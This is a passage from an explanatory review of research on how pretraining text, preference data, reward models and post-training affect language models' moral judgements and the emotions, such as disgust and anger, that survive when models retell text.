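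A model can give a moral foundation less weight than the average person does and still give it substantial weight. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) gave 90 similar scenarios to six chat models, five times each. Every model rated violations of care and fairness as worse, on average, than violations of the three binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) taken together. But loyalty had by far the lowest average, and the combined figure hides how severe some of the purity ratings were. Grok 3 and Mistral rated purity violations "extremely wrong" more often than they gave any other rating. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated them slightly worse on average than care violations (2.36 against 2.31).

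The models were also most consistent about purity when they rated the same scenarios again. But the study didn't compare them with people, and the scenarios aren't equally serious. Sex with a frozen chicken may be a more extreme example of impurity than laughing at someone who forgot a line is of cruelty.

Small changes in wording can also alter models' moral judgments. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabeling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' choices. Kirgis asked for ratings of single acts, which avoids the problem of option labels. The broad pattern across many models is more trustworthy than any one model's score.

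Models also seem to understate purity when they describe other people's values. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Aliah Zewail and colleagues asked several GPT models to estimate the moral values of the average person in 48 countries, and compared the answers with a survey of about 93,000 people. The models tended to overestimate concern for care and underestimate concern for purity. They also underestimated overall moral concern in some non-Western countries, including Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. If these models had absorbed too much emphasis on purity from their training text, we would expect them to overestimate people's concern for it.

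### Pretraining or post-training?

All of Kirgis's models had been through post-training, so their low weight on purity may not come from the corpus. The scores clustered by company, and Kirgis thinks the companies' fine-tuning methods may be responsible, though he can't confirm it. Differences between the companies' reward models could also contribute.

Results from older models hint that post-training matters. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) gave psychological questionnaires to several BERT-type models that had not gone through preference training. These models emphasized purity, authority and loyalty more than politically moderate Americans do. If text alone produces that emphasis, the later training of chat models must have more than cancelled it.

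Research on GPT-3 suggests something similar. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues asked each question on a moral foundations questionnaire 50 times and kept the most common answer. According to Zangari and colleagues, the larger GPT-3 models gave answers closer to people's than the smaller ones did. Kirgis found the reverse among later chat models. Greater scale may bring a model's answers closer to those of the people who wrote its training text, and more intensive post-training may then move them away again.

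Neither comparison isolates the effect of post-training, because the older models also differ from today's in size, design and training text. The questionnaires also mostly covered general principles, whereas Kirgis used specific acts. Oliver and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' scores on these two kinds of test did not correlate. Better evidence would come from giving Kirgis's scenarios to matched pairs of base and post-trained models, such as those Yu and colleagues studied, although a base model's ratings would still depend on the kind of speaker the prompt suggested.

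### Training on partisan tweets

The closest thing to a causal test of what models take from charged text is a study of hostility between groups. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and used another model to classify each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. They measured favouritism by how much higher the odds of a positive sentence were after "We are", and hostility by how much higher the odds of a negative sentence were after "They are".

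| Source of the sentences | Favouritism towards "we" | Hostility towards "they" |
|---|---|---|
| Four pretraining corpora | 68% | 69% |
| Language models, pooled | 93% | 115% |
| GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ before partisan training | 86% | 82% |
| The same models after partisan training | 361% | 550% |
| ChatGPT in real conversations | 71% | 40% |
| ChatGPT's users in those conversations | 117% | 120% |

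Most of the evidence suggests that the models were about as hostile as the human text, since 42 of the 56 were statistically indistinguishable from the human average. The pooled models were more hostile than the corpora, but this may reflect a few exceptionally high scores rather than a general amplification of hostility in training. The comparison is also inexact because many of the models had trained on other corpora, and a sentence that opens with a bare "They are" may resemble an angry post more than a typical sentence from the middle of an article.

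Post-training seems to reduce hostility. When Hu and colleagues compared models of the same size with and without instruction tuning, the tuned ones were significantly less hostile towards "they", but no less favourable towards "we".

To test the effect of the text itself, the researchers further trained models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ (instruction-tuned BLOOM) families on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. The models were still trained to predict the next token, and only the text changed. Before this training, the odds of a negative sentence were 1.8 times as high after "They are" as after "We are". Afterward, they were 6.5 times as high. For example, the smallest GPT-2 model trained on Republican tweets wrote, "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America."

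The team then repeated the training of that GPT-2 model with some sentences removed. Removing every hostile sentence about "them" reduced the bias, as did removing every favourable sentence about "us". Removing both kinds lowered favouritism and hostility to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below. This is good evidence that the emotional content of the text, and not just its political subject matter, caused much of the change.

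Removing only half of these sentences made little difference. If the model had learned its hostility only from sentences the filter could identify, removing half of the hostile ones should have roughly halved the odds of a negative sentence about "them". The smaller effect suggests that the model also learned hostility from the rest of the text. A tweet can attack the other party by name without using "they", and the filter will have missed some hostile sentences. Developers who want to reduce the influence of charged text might likewise find that removing the most obvious examples achieves less than they expect.

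This experiment is still very different from pretraining on a whole corpus. The models had at most three billion parameters, and their additional training text was entirely partisan. In a real corpus, angry tweets would be a small part of the text, and the model could learn to associate them with Twitter. Group hostility is different from a norm, since a model can learn to call opponents evil without learning any rule about what people must not do. The study also didn't measure disgust.

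*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), a later study of full pretraining corpora, classified the political leaning of documents in the training data of Pythia, Falcon and Olmo 3, whose corpora do not overlap. The leaning of the training data correlated strongly with the political positions of most of the base models, so the connection doesn't depend on post-training or on a single shared dataset. The evidence is correlational, though, and political leaning is only loosely related to emotional charge, since a tweet about a tax cut and a tweet about a revolting crime could lean the same way.

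## What preference data and reward models add

Preference training could strengthen or weaken any emotional charge a model took from its corpus, depending on which answers people choose when they compare two and how training turns those choices into scores.

### How agreement becomes reward

Suppose a user says that his brother-in-law spat in the stew and asks what to do. One answer calls the man disgusting and says to throw him out. The other suggests talking to him once the guests have gone. A reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and developers usually fit these scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

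P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Only the difference between the scores matters. If they are equal, the formula predicts an even split. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, and as with next-token prediction, the best fit is where the predicted probability equals the observed share. If a share *p* of raters prefer A, the gap is therefore:

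*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub> = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

When 90% of raters prefer the calm answer, its score should be higher than the other answer's by ln 9, or about 2.2. When only 60% prefer it, the gap should be ln 1.5, or about 0.4. Developers often collect just one label per pair, so the reward model has to estimate the level of agreement from similar pairs.

The formula doesn't include how strongly raters feel. Someone nauseated by one answer and someone who slightly prefers the other each contribute one label. Emotional charge can widen a gap only by leading more people to make the same choice, and they may choose the calm answer. If spitting revolts nearly all raters but they also dislike being shouted at by a chatbot, the large gap will favour the answer that doesn't mention disgust.

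### Whether people agree more about charged content

Nobody seems to have sorted preference pairs by emotional charge and compared how much raters agree on them. The closest evidence comes from people who label offensive or taboo posts, and it is mixed.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports how well raters agreed on labels for tweets, using Fleiss' κ, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.71 for adult content, 0.50 for sorting tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, and 0.25 for scams. Raters gave the same label more than 97% of the time for both adult content and scams, and the κ for scams is low partly because scams are rare, so the gap between these two scores is weak evidence that raters agree more about taboo content than about ordinary dishonesty. The gap was also much smaller in the samples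 from English-speaking countries, where the scores were 0.53 and 0.33.

Annotators can agree less often about offensive language than about harmless language. Five people labelled each of about 8,300 Amharic tweets for *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024), and all five agreed on 49% of the normal tweets, 38% of the hateful ones and 31% of those that were offensive but not hateful.

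How much people disagree about what is offensive also depends on the subject. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate how offensive they found social media comments. They measured disagreement by how much the majority verdicts varied between eight world regions. It was lowest for comments expressing moral sentiment (0.31) and highest for those mentioning groups defined by religion, gender or sexual orientation (0.47). A third set of comments scored 0.41, but it is a poor baseline because the comments were chosen for having divided earlier raters. Comments about religious and sexual minorities can be as emotionally charged as any, and people in different regions often disagreed about which were offensive.

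Agreement about what is offensive can almost disappear on politically disputed topics. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), the agreement score between Republicans and Democrats was 0.34 in general, but only 0.05 on abortion and −0.01 on guns. The scores appear to measure agreement beyond chance. If so, the two groups agreed on guns no more than chance would predict.

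In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied requests to an AI system rather than social media posts. They had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests, most of them deliberately borderline. People disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the harm scale. They rated requests involving direct dangers, such as harm to children, as more harmful, and those involving psychological or social dangers as less harmful. People who cared more about power and authority gave slightly more weight to sexual content.

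These results suggest that agreement depends less on how charged a norm is than on whether people share the feeling behind it. Almost everyone objects to helping someone traffic children, which Li and colleagues used as their example of maximum harm. Abortion and guns also provoke strong emotion, but people feel it on opposing sides. Preference training should therefore produce its largest gaps for charged norms that people agree on. Pretraining text probably favours charged norms that people dispute, so the two stages may give extra weight to different norms.

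However, a norm can be settled without being emotionally charged. Raters would presumably agree just as firmly that an answer should give the right tax deadline. To find out whether emotional charge has its own effect, researchers would have to compare charged and uncharged norms that people accept equally widely.

For *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022), workers read 38,000 exchanges with early chatbots and wrote about 99,000 moral rules that the replies followed or broke. They labelled each rule with its moral foundations, how serious it would be to break it, and what share of people worldwide would probably accept it. Three other workers then labelled each rule out of context. As a first attempt, researchers could use these labels to check whether workers agree more about rules concerning sanctity than about equally serious rules concerning fairness. They would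 still need separate ratings of disgust and anger.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Calculating reward gaps assumes that each label reflects a real preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this on PRISM, a large collection of rated conversations with chatbots, and on the PluriHarms ratings. When one person had rated two very similar items, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

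Random labels shrink every gap. Suppose 90% of people with a real preference choose the calm answer, but 30% of all labels are coin flips. The observed agreement falls to 78% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5), and the gap falls from 2.2 to about 1.3. If raters mostly answer randomly when they have no feelings about the content, as with the greeting, charged content would keep more of its gap than bland content. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed people's inconsistency about generic content to having no opinion, and their inconsistency about moral content mostly to forming an opinion on the spot. But they classified only 44 cases, all of which they had selected for being inconsistent, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of content draws more random answers.

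Inconsistent raters also lowered the average harm rating in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the raters judged the requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Preference data may therefore understate how strongly attentive people object to harmful content. However, raters who score nearly everything close to 100 may instead look consistent because the scale leaves them little room to vary.

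Developers increasingly use another model to judge responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes UltraFeedback, a dataset that uses AI-generated feedback because it is cheaper and has broader coverage. This could change which norms get large gaps. If people split 60 to 40 on a contested question and the judging model picks the majority answer every time, the data will show nearly complete agreement, and the gap will be far larger than 0.4.

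### What one preference dataset contains

The most detailed audit of moral content in preference data covers hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up a list of seven broad values and labelled 6,501 items from the dataset with the value that best fitted each. Information seeking accounted for 36.96% of the items, wisdom and knowledge for 30.75%, and duty and accountability for 9.52%. Civility, empathy and well-being each accounted for between 6% and 8%, and the combined category of justice and the rights of people and animals for 3.12%.

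More than two-thirds of the items were therefore mainly requests for information, such as where to get a flu vaccination, so charged norms are unlikely to dominate hh-rlhf by number. But a few thousand pairs with large gaps could still determine how a model handles a shocking request.

The labels describe topics and don't measure emotional charge. Obi and colleagues filed a user's plan to rob his dentist under duty, a request to compare Latinos to animals under civility, and a question about buying a slave under justice. Any of these could provoke outrage, while other items under the same headings may provoke none, so adding up the four or five categories that sound more moral would not give the share of items that are emotionally charged.

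The 6,501 items also pool the answers people chose with those they rejected. Obi and colleagues trained a classifier on their labels and applied it to the chosen and rejected answers separately across the whole dataset. Justice and rights made up 1.76% of both groups, while knowledge made up 33.84% of the chosen answers and 33.71% of the rejected ones. This similarity is to be expected, because both answers in a pair respond to the same conversation and usually share its topic. But a reward model learns from the differences between the two answers, which these labels hardly capture. An audit of charged norms would have to record whether the preferred answer expressed more or less disgust and anger than the rejected one.

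*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) offers a small hint that preferred answers discuss morality calmly. It looks for features in a reward model's activations that go with answers people prefer, and one of the example features responds to ethical considerations such as privacy, respect and responsible communication. But a few hand-picked features can't show what the reward model favours overall, and GPT-4o wrote the features' descriptions.

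### Scoring every word as an answer

Reward models allow a more direct test, because researchers can give them any answer and see its score. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 in those built on Google's Gemma 2.

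To see how scores varied with emotion, they used a standard word list that grades words from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Positive words scored higher, as expected given the question. In eight of the ten models, scores also rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones, so moving from a mildly pleasant word to a delightful one changed the score more than moving from a mildly unpleasant word to a horrific one.

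A reward model that separates bad things poorly is an unlikely source of finely graded disgust, but how well the models separated them depended on the question. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, and on average scores varied more steeply among negative words than among positive ones. Only five of the ten models showed this reversal on their own. The models seem to make the finest distinctions among words that suit the question, so asking them to condemn something might reveal distinctions that don't appear with a cheerful question. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking raters only which answer is better, never which is worse, may make reward models less sensitive to how bad an answer is.

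Results for longer answers suggest that avoiding condemnation somewhat raises an answer's score. The team searched for phrases that scored highly with one of the Gemma-based models. Phrases that stressed how subjective the question was scored well for both the best and the worst thing ever, especially the worst. However, single words and artificial phrases are very different from moral advice.

The clearest sign of a taboo came from comparing the models with people. On the website EloEverything, visitors choose which of two Wikipedia subjects they rank higher. Christian and colleagues collected about 1.8 million of these choices, covering some 7,500 subjects, and had the reward models score the same subjects. People ranked "Human sexual activity" 45th, while its average rank among the models was 5,913th. For "Black people", the ranks were about 203rd and 6,591st. People ranked the Holocaust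 last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher.

The visitors aren't a representative sample, but their unusual tastes are unlikely to explain differences this large. A likelier explanation, which Christian and colleagues favour, is that sexual terms and the names of minorities appear often in the answers raters reject as harmful, so the reward model learns to penalise the words themselves. Preference data could therefore attach a penalty to an innocent subject because it appears alongside offensive remarks. This amplifies a taboo on mentioning something rather than a norm against doing it, so a model might avoid the word "sex" and still judge sexual behaviour leniently.

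Common words also scored higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect was significant in five of the ten models for the question about the greatest thing and in eight for the question about the worst. A word's frequency has nothing to do with whether it is a good answer, so the researchers suspect that the scores partly reflect what the models learned in pretraining.

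### What reward models inherit from pretraining

A leak of this kind is plausible because developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model to output a score. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues tested whether the starting model affects the values in the scores. They gave ten leading reward models 54 versions of a question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and compared how the models ranked words from two psychological dictionaries.

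The first dictionary covers agency (words such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (words such as "love" and "friendship"). In answer to the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed on the negative questions, as expected if the rankings reflect what the models value. Cohen's *d*, which measures the difference between groups in standard deviations, was between 0.40 and 0.43. If the rankings followed bell curves, a random ranking from the family that favoured a category would place it higher than a random ranking from the other family about 61% of the time.

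The second dictionary covers the five moral foundations. On the positive questions, Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based models did, while Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher. The sanctity result is hard to read as evidence that pretraining affects how much a reward model values purity, because Gemma-based models ranked sanctity words higher both as the best thing and as the worst thing. They may give these words higher scores whatever the question.

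Christian and colleagues also tested only the dictionary's words for virtues, not its words for vices. Defilement disgusts people, but a model's score for holiness is weak evidence of how it responds to defilement. The experiment therefore can't show whether reward models inherit disgust.

The team found that the two families already differed on agency and communion before any preference training. The pretrained versions of two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, showed the same difference in the kinds of words their next-token probabilities favoured.

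The researchers then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings for both. With one dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With a second dataset, they used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs. More data reduced the inherited gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove it.

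That figure does not apply to every model. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after about 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another team still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000. However, that team used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, and it may have preserved the model's values too. Nobody has run the same experiment on words for disgusting or outrageous acts, which might need more or less data.

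### Why pretraining preferences survive tuning

Even a perfect reward model would not erase what a language model learned earlier. Developers usually train for high reward while penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point, because a model that chases reward alone can degenerate into nonsense. The ideal result of this compromise has an exact form:

π<sub>after</sub>(*y* | *x*) = π<sub>before</sub>(*y* | *x*) × *e*<sup>β*r*(*x*, *y*)</sup> / *Z*<sub>*x*</sub>

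Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to request *x*, before or after tuning. The number β sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty, and *Z*<sub>*x*</sub> rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For any two answers to the same request, *Z*<sub>*x*</sub> cancels out:

odds after tuning = odds before tuning × *e*<sup>β × reward gap</sup>

Tuning multiplies the old odds and never replaces them. Suppose that, of the two answers about the stew, the model would give the furious one 80% of the time before tuning, so the odds in its favour are 4 to 1. The effect of tuning depends on how many raters prefer the calm answer:

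| Raters who prefer the calm answer | Reward gap | Furious answer after tuning, β = 1 | Furious answer after tuning, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 73% | 64% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 31% | 5% |

When raters have no shared preference, preference training leaves the balance from earlier training unchanged, however strong the tuning. Raters are most likely to divide evenly on contested subjects, where the corpus probably also contains the most moral anger. Preference training may therefore correct the model least where the pretraining text is most heated. Tone is the exception, since people on both sides of the abortion debate can agree to reject a furious answer if they prefer a civil one, even though they disagree about the norm.

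An inherited bias in the reward model adds to this persistence. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the calm answer, which should give it a reward lead of 0.4, but the reward model's own pretraining cuts that lead to 0.2. With β at 1, the tuned model would give the furious answer about 77% of the time instead of 73%. The corpus then affects the result twice, through the language model's starting odds and through the reward. A reward model whose pretraining favoured calm answers would instead reduce the persistence.

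Real training only approximates the formula, and instruction tuning will usually have changed the starting odds before preference training begins. Chat models' low ratings for purity violations could arise because raters, or the models that stand in for them, prefer answers that don't moralise about disgusting but harmless acts. Instruction tuning could explain the ratings equally well. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could give a model the same charged and uncharged cases before and after preference training, then compare the change in the odds of its answers with the reward gaps between those answers.

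## What models keep and drop when they retell emotional text

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a long message about a brother-in-law who spat in the stew. The summary might report the spitting but omit the guests' revulsion, so its reader wouldn't learn how strongly people objected. Or it might mention the revulsion but call the incident "unpleasant behaviour at dinner", so the reader wouldn't learn what they objected to. To study what models keep and drop, researchers use transmission chains, in which a model retells a text, then retells its own version, and so on.

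### Threats and bad news in ChatGPT's summaries

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT material from five earlier experiments with people. They asked it to shorten each story, gave it back its own summary with the same request, and stopped after three steps. They ran five chains per experiment and recorded which details of the original survived.

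In one story, a girl flying to Australia has some bad experiences, such as sitting near a man with a nasty cold, and some good ones, such as a move to business class. In its retellings, ChatGPT kept a larger share of the bad events than of the good ones, a gap of about 12 percentage points (β = 0.117). The girl also sees a man take an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft. ChatGPT mostly interpreted ambiguous details like this one negatively.

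The largest effect was for threats. When retelling a report on a fictional running shoe, ChatGPT kept warnings, such as one that the strap could cause sprained ankles, far more often than other statements (β = 0.523). Statements that were negative but not threatening, such as one that the fabric may smell if not cleaned properly, had only a small advantage over neutral ones (β = 0.070). Smelly fabric is closer to disgust than a sprained ankle is, and this experiment suggests that such unpleasantness matters much less than danger.

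The closest thing to a norm violation was a student's affair with a professor, which appeared in a test comparing social with non-social information. ChatGPT kept more of the social information (β = 0.321), mainly because it tended to keep gossip. People in the original experiment had remembered gossip and other social information equally well. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that the model may favour emotive social information more than people do, but the gossip came from a single, mostly negative story.

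ChatGPT also preserved the overall mood of stories. In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT retell 116 short stories that people had written to be happy or sad. Human raters found that the emotion stayed very stable over three retellings, as it did when people retold the same stories.

In both studies, ChatGPT made most of its changes in the first retelling and few after that. Among people, a norm's small advantage can compound over many generations, but it has little chance to do so in a chain of retellings that soon stops changing.

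### What a summary can reveal about a corpus

Acerbi and Stubbersfield infer that the kinds of content ChatGPT favoured are widespread in its training data. They argue that people may have evolved to attend to threats and gossip, but a language model has no such history, so its biases must come from its training material. People have been choosing what to repeat for centuries, so the text they left behind should contain more of what they like. If this is right, the experiments are indirect evidence that pretraining corpora over-represent emotionally charged content.

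However, a summariser's habits are weak evidence about how common something is in a corpus. When a model summarises a story, it predicts what a summary of that story would contain. Suppose only 1% of product reviews mention a danger, but people who summarise those reviews nearly always include it. A model trained on this text would learn to keep dangers in its summaries even though few reviews mention them. This may be good summarising. The shoe report was meant to help a friend who wanted to buy the shoes and who would presumably want to know about the ankles.

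OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on human preferences before releasing it, so its summaries partly reflect what raters liked. Even if the bias comes from training, it may not come from the pretraining corpus. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) uses a similar method for the more modest purpose of exposing a model's priors, meaning the expectations it applies to any text.

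### Disgust fades while anger survives

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) used much longer chains and tracked specific emotions. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a social media post by someone who is leaving a job after five years, starting a new one and moving to Seattle. The facts stayed the same, but each version expressed a different emotion (anger, anxiety, disgust, joy or hope). At each step, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash received the latest text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each emotion, and at the end of each chain they asked the model to share the final text with a human reader. A language model judged which of the five emotions best fitted each text.

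| Emotion in the original post | Still recognised after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After the rewrite for a human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 100% | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 99% | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 100% | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 16% | 4% | 1% |

Of the texts that began as disgusted, the judge classified 61% as hopeful and 33% as anxious after 100 steps. Most of the loss of disgust came early. If disgust had kept disappearing as fast as in the first ten steps, fewer than one text in ten million would still have expressed it at the end.

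Human retellers do nearly the reverse, at least in the United States. Breithaupt and colleagues cite earlier work in which disgusting stories stayed especially stable when Americans retold them.

Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that simple emotions survive retelling, while more complex ones, which involve moral evaluation or thoughts of the future, do not. A simpler explanation may be that the posts differ in how much they describe events. The angry writer describes a betrayal and a forced departure, events a summary would normally include. The disgusted writer relies on moral condemnation and the language of contamination, which a model could easily leave out as unimportant. Disgust might have survived better in a post about a specific event, such as a manager spitting in the coffee.

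The post expressing disgust also expressed strong anger. The judge scored it 5.0 for disgust and 3.98 for anger on a scale from 0 to 5, and after 100 steps these scores had fallen to 1.57 and 1.39. Anger faded in this post even though it survived in the post about betrayal, so there is no general rule that anger lasts.

The experiment's design has other limits. With only one post per emotion, the 100 chains show how reliably Gemini transforms the disgusted post but little about how it treats other texts expressing disgust. None of the posts states a norm. The judge also had to choose one of five emotions, with no "neutral" option, so it might have labeled a flat message about a new job in a new city as hopeful because hope was the closest match.

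Using a model as the judge adds another uncertainty, because models can rely too heavily on individual words. *BAIT* (2026) tested whether models could find the passages in news articles that trigger readers' cognitive biases. Of the passages that models wrongly marked as triggers of negativity bias, 59% contained a negative word, compared with 20% of random text. A model judging retellings in the same way might miss the disgust in one that drops words like "revolting", even if the events would still disgust a human reader.

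The final rewrite changed some emotions more than all the previous steps combined. Anger fell from 94% to 59%, and 37% of the angry posts now counted as hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that mentioning a human reader prompts the model to be helpful, and that the model treats being helpful as being positive. This step is the most relevant to ordinary users, who receive text written for people rather than for other AI agents.

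Gemini muted positive emotion too. In a companion experiment, five versions of a career announcement ranged from a flat statement of fact to one with capital letters and crying. The most emotional version fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point intensity scale over 100 steps. The second most emotional fell from 5.05 to 1.50, ending below a version that had started with only mild feeling.

### Moral language in news summaries

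News articles often contain moral language. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) used 400 articles in which people had marked the words for events that carried a moral judgement. Each article had about 24 marks, including repeated words. Three models each summarised 60 of the articles in up to 200 words.

An ordinary summary kept between five and six of the marked words on average. Asking the model to preserve the article's moral framing added less than one more, but giving it a list of the marked words raised the total to between nine and ten. So the models could include more moral language but left it out by default, possibly in part because they didn't recognise it. When Liscio and colleagues asked the models to find the morally loaded words themselves, the models' F1 scores were only 22 to 24 out of 100, while a smaller model trained for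 the task scored 47.

A count of words may exaggerate how much moral meaning a summary loses. Crowd workers highlighted the morally framed passages in each article and rated how well the summaries preserved them. Llama 3 70B's ordinary summaries averaged 3.15 out of 5, and those it wrote with the list averaged 3.33, although the list had increased the number of marked words by about 70%. Liscio and colleagues also didn't compare moral words with neutral ones. Any summary of a long article drops most of its words, so the study can't show whether the models dropped moral language more readily than other language.

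Journalists often leave condemnation to the people they quote, and quotations tend to be lost in long chains of retellings. Ghafouri and Ferrara also passed a 195-word article about library renovations through 100 steps, which cut it to about 50 words. Quotations, claims and hedged statements typically disappeared within one to three steps, while the name of the city always survived. Retelling might similarly remove a mayor's furious words about a scandal and keep only the account of the scandal itself.

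### Keeping the event and losing the tone

The 2023 finding that ChatGPT favoured negative material is compatible with the 2026 finding that Gemini made it more positive. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which events survived, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara measured the emotional tone of the text that remained. A model can keep a negative event and soften its tone in the same sentence. For example, it might retell "a revolting man with a streaming cold coughed all over her" as "she sat next to a man who was ill", which keeps the bad event but loses most of the disgust.

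Breithaupt and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The people who wrote the stories had been told to avoid emotion words such as "happy" and "sad", so the events had to convey the emotion, and a model that kept the events would keep the emotion too.

The models also differ in age, training and instructions, and nobody seems to have given the older stories to Gemini or the Seattle posts to the ChatGPT of 2023. Some of the earlier preference for threats may persist. Ghafouri and Ferrara passed a text with four arguments about a controversial campus speaker through their chains, and the physical safety argument survived better than the weaker arguments about education and the university's reputation. People who read the final version rated safety as more important than readers of the original did (4.43 against 4.00 out of 5). But the free speech argument survived almost as well, so Gemini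 may have been keeping strong arguments rather than threats.

Losing the tone of a story about a norm matters less if readers can supply the emotion themselves. A plain report that someone spat in the stew will still disgust most people, and they will still know he shouldn't have. The loss matters more when readers learn of the rule from the witnesses' reaction, as with an unfamiliar religious taboo. If the summary leaves out the witnesses' horror, readers may not realize that anyone did something wrong.

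Retelling can weaken moral judgement even when the original contains little emotion. Ghafouri and Ferrara had people read either a calm, balanced text about how organisations use personal data or a version that had been through 100 retelling steps and the final rewrite. Readers of the retold version were less inclined to call organisations irresponsible for failing to balance the competing concerns (5.42 against 5.92 out of 7). The original contained no outrage, so the difference more likely came from lost content. After 100 steps, on average fewer than one of the text's three perspectives remained.

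### How far post-training explains the milder tone

Preference training is an obvious suspect, because raters may prefer calm answers. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, offer one of the few direct comparisons of base and tuned models. They passed 20 texts through chains of 50 steps, using six tuned models and three kinds of instruction, and measured properties such as toxicity and positivity. To estimate where a property would settle, they fitted a straight line:

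final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads towards *I*/(1 − *s*), whatever the starting point. They call this point an attractor and define its strength as 1 − *s*. For example, if *I* is 0.01 and *s* is 0.1, a text with a toxicity of 0.9 falls to 0.10 after one chain and 0.02 after two, and eventually settles at about 0.011. The strength is 0.9, so little of the original toxicity remains after one chain.

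Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero, while positivity changed little when the models only had to rephrase the text. Perez and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B. Tuning hardly changed where toxicity and positivity settled, but it seemed to strengthen the pull towards low toxicity. Post-training may therefore speed up a change that the base model would make anyway, perhaps because developers had already filtered its training data. Toxicity is only a rough measure of moral emotion, though.

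Surveys also suggest that post-training makes models kinder, but not specifically that it softens emotion. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, had 18 models answer survey questions as people with particular backgrounds, and compared the answers with those of real respondents. They ranked the options for each question from least to most benevolent and calculated:

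bias = Σ (*i*/*N*) × (*F*<sub>*i*</sub> − *G*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *N* is the number of options, and *F*<sub>*i*</sub> and *G*<sub>*i*</sub> are the shares of models' and people's answers that fall on option *i*. If a question has four options and 10% of a model's answers are one option higher than people's, the bias is 0.025 (0.1 × ¼). The average was 0.027, so the models were only slightly more benevolent than people. The bias was largest for avoiding harm (0.066) and for giving socially approved answers (0.059).

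"Emotional softening", the category closest to the muting in the telephone games, showed almost no bias (0.001), and for Gemini 3 Flash the bias was slightly negative (−0.007). The loss of disgust in Gemini's retellings may therefore come from how it summarises and rewrites text rather than from a mildness in everything it does. But Li and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, and they caution that results may differ for free-form answers.

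They also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at five sizes. Tuning raised the overall benevolence bias at every size except three billion parameters. This figure combines all six categories, so it shows that tuning made most of the models' output kinder, but not that it softened the emotions in that output.

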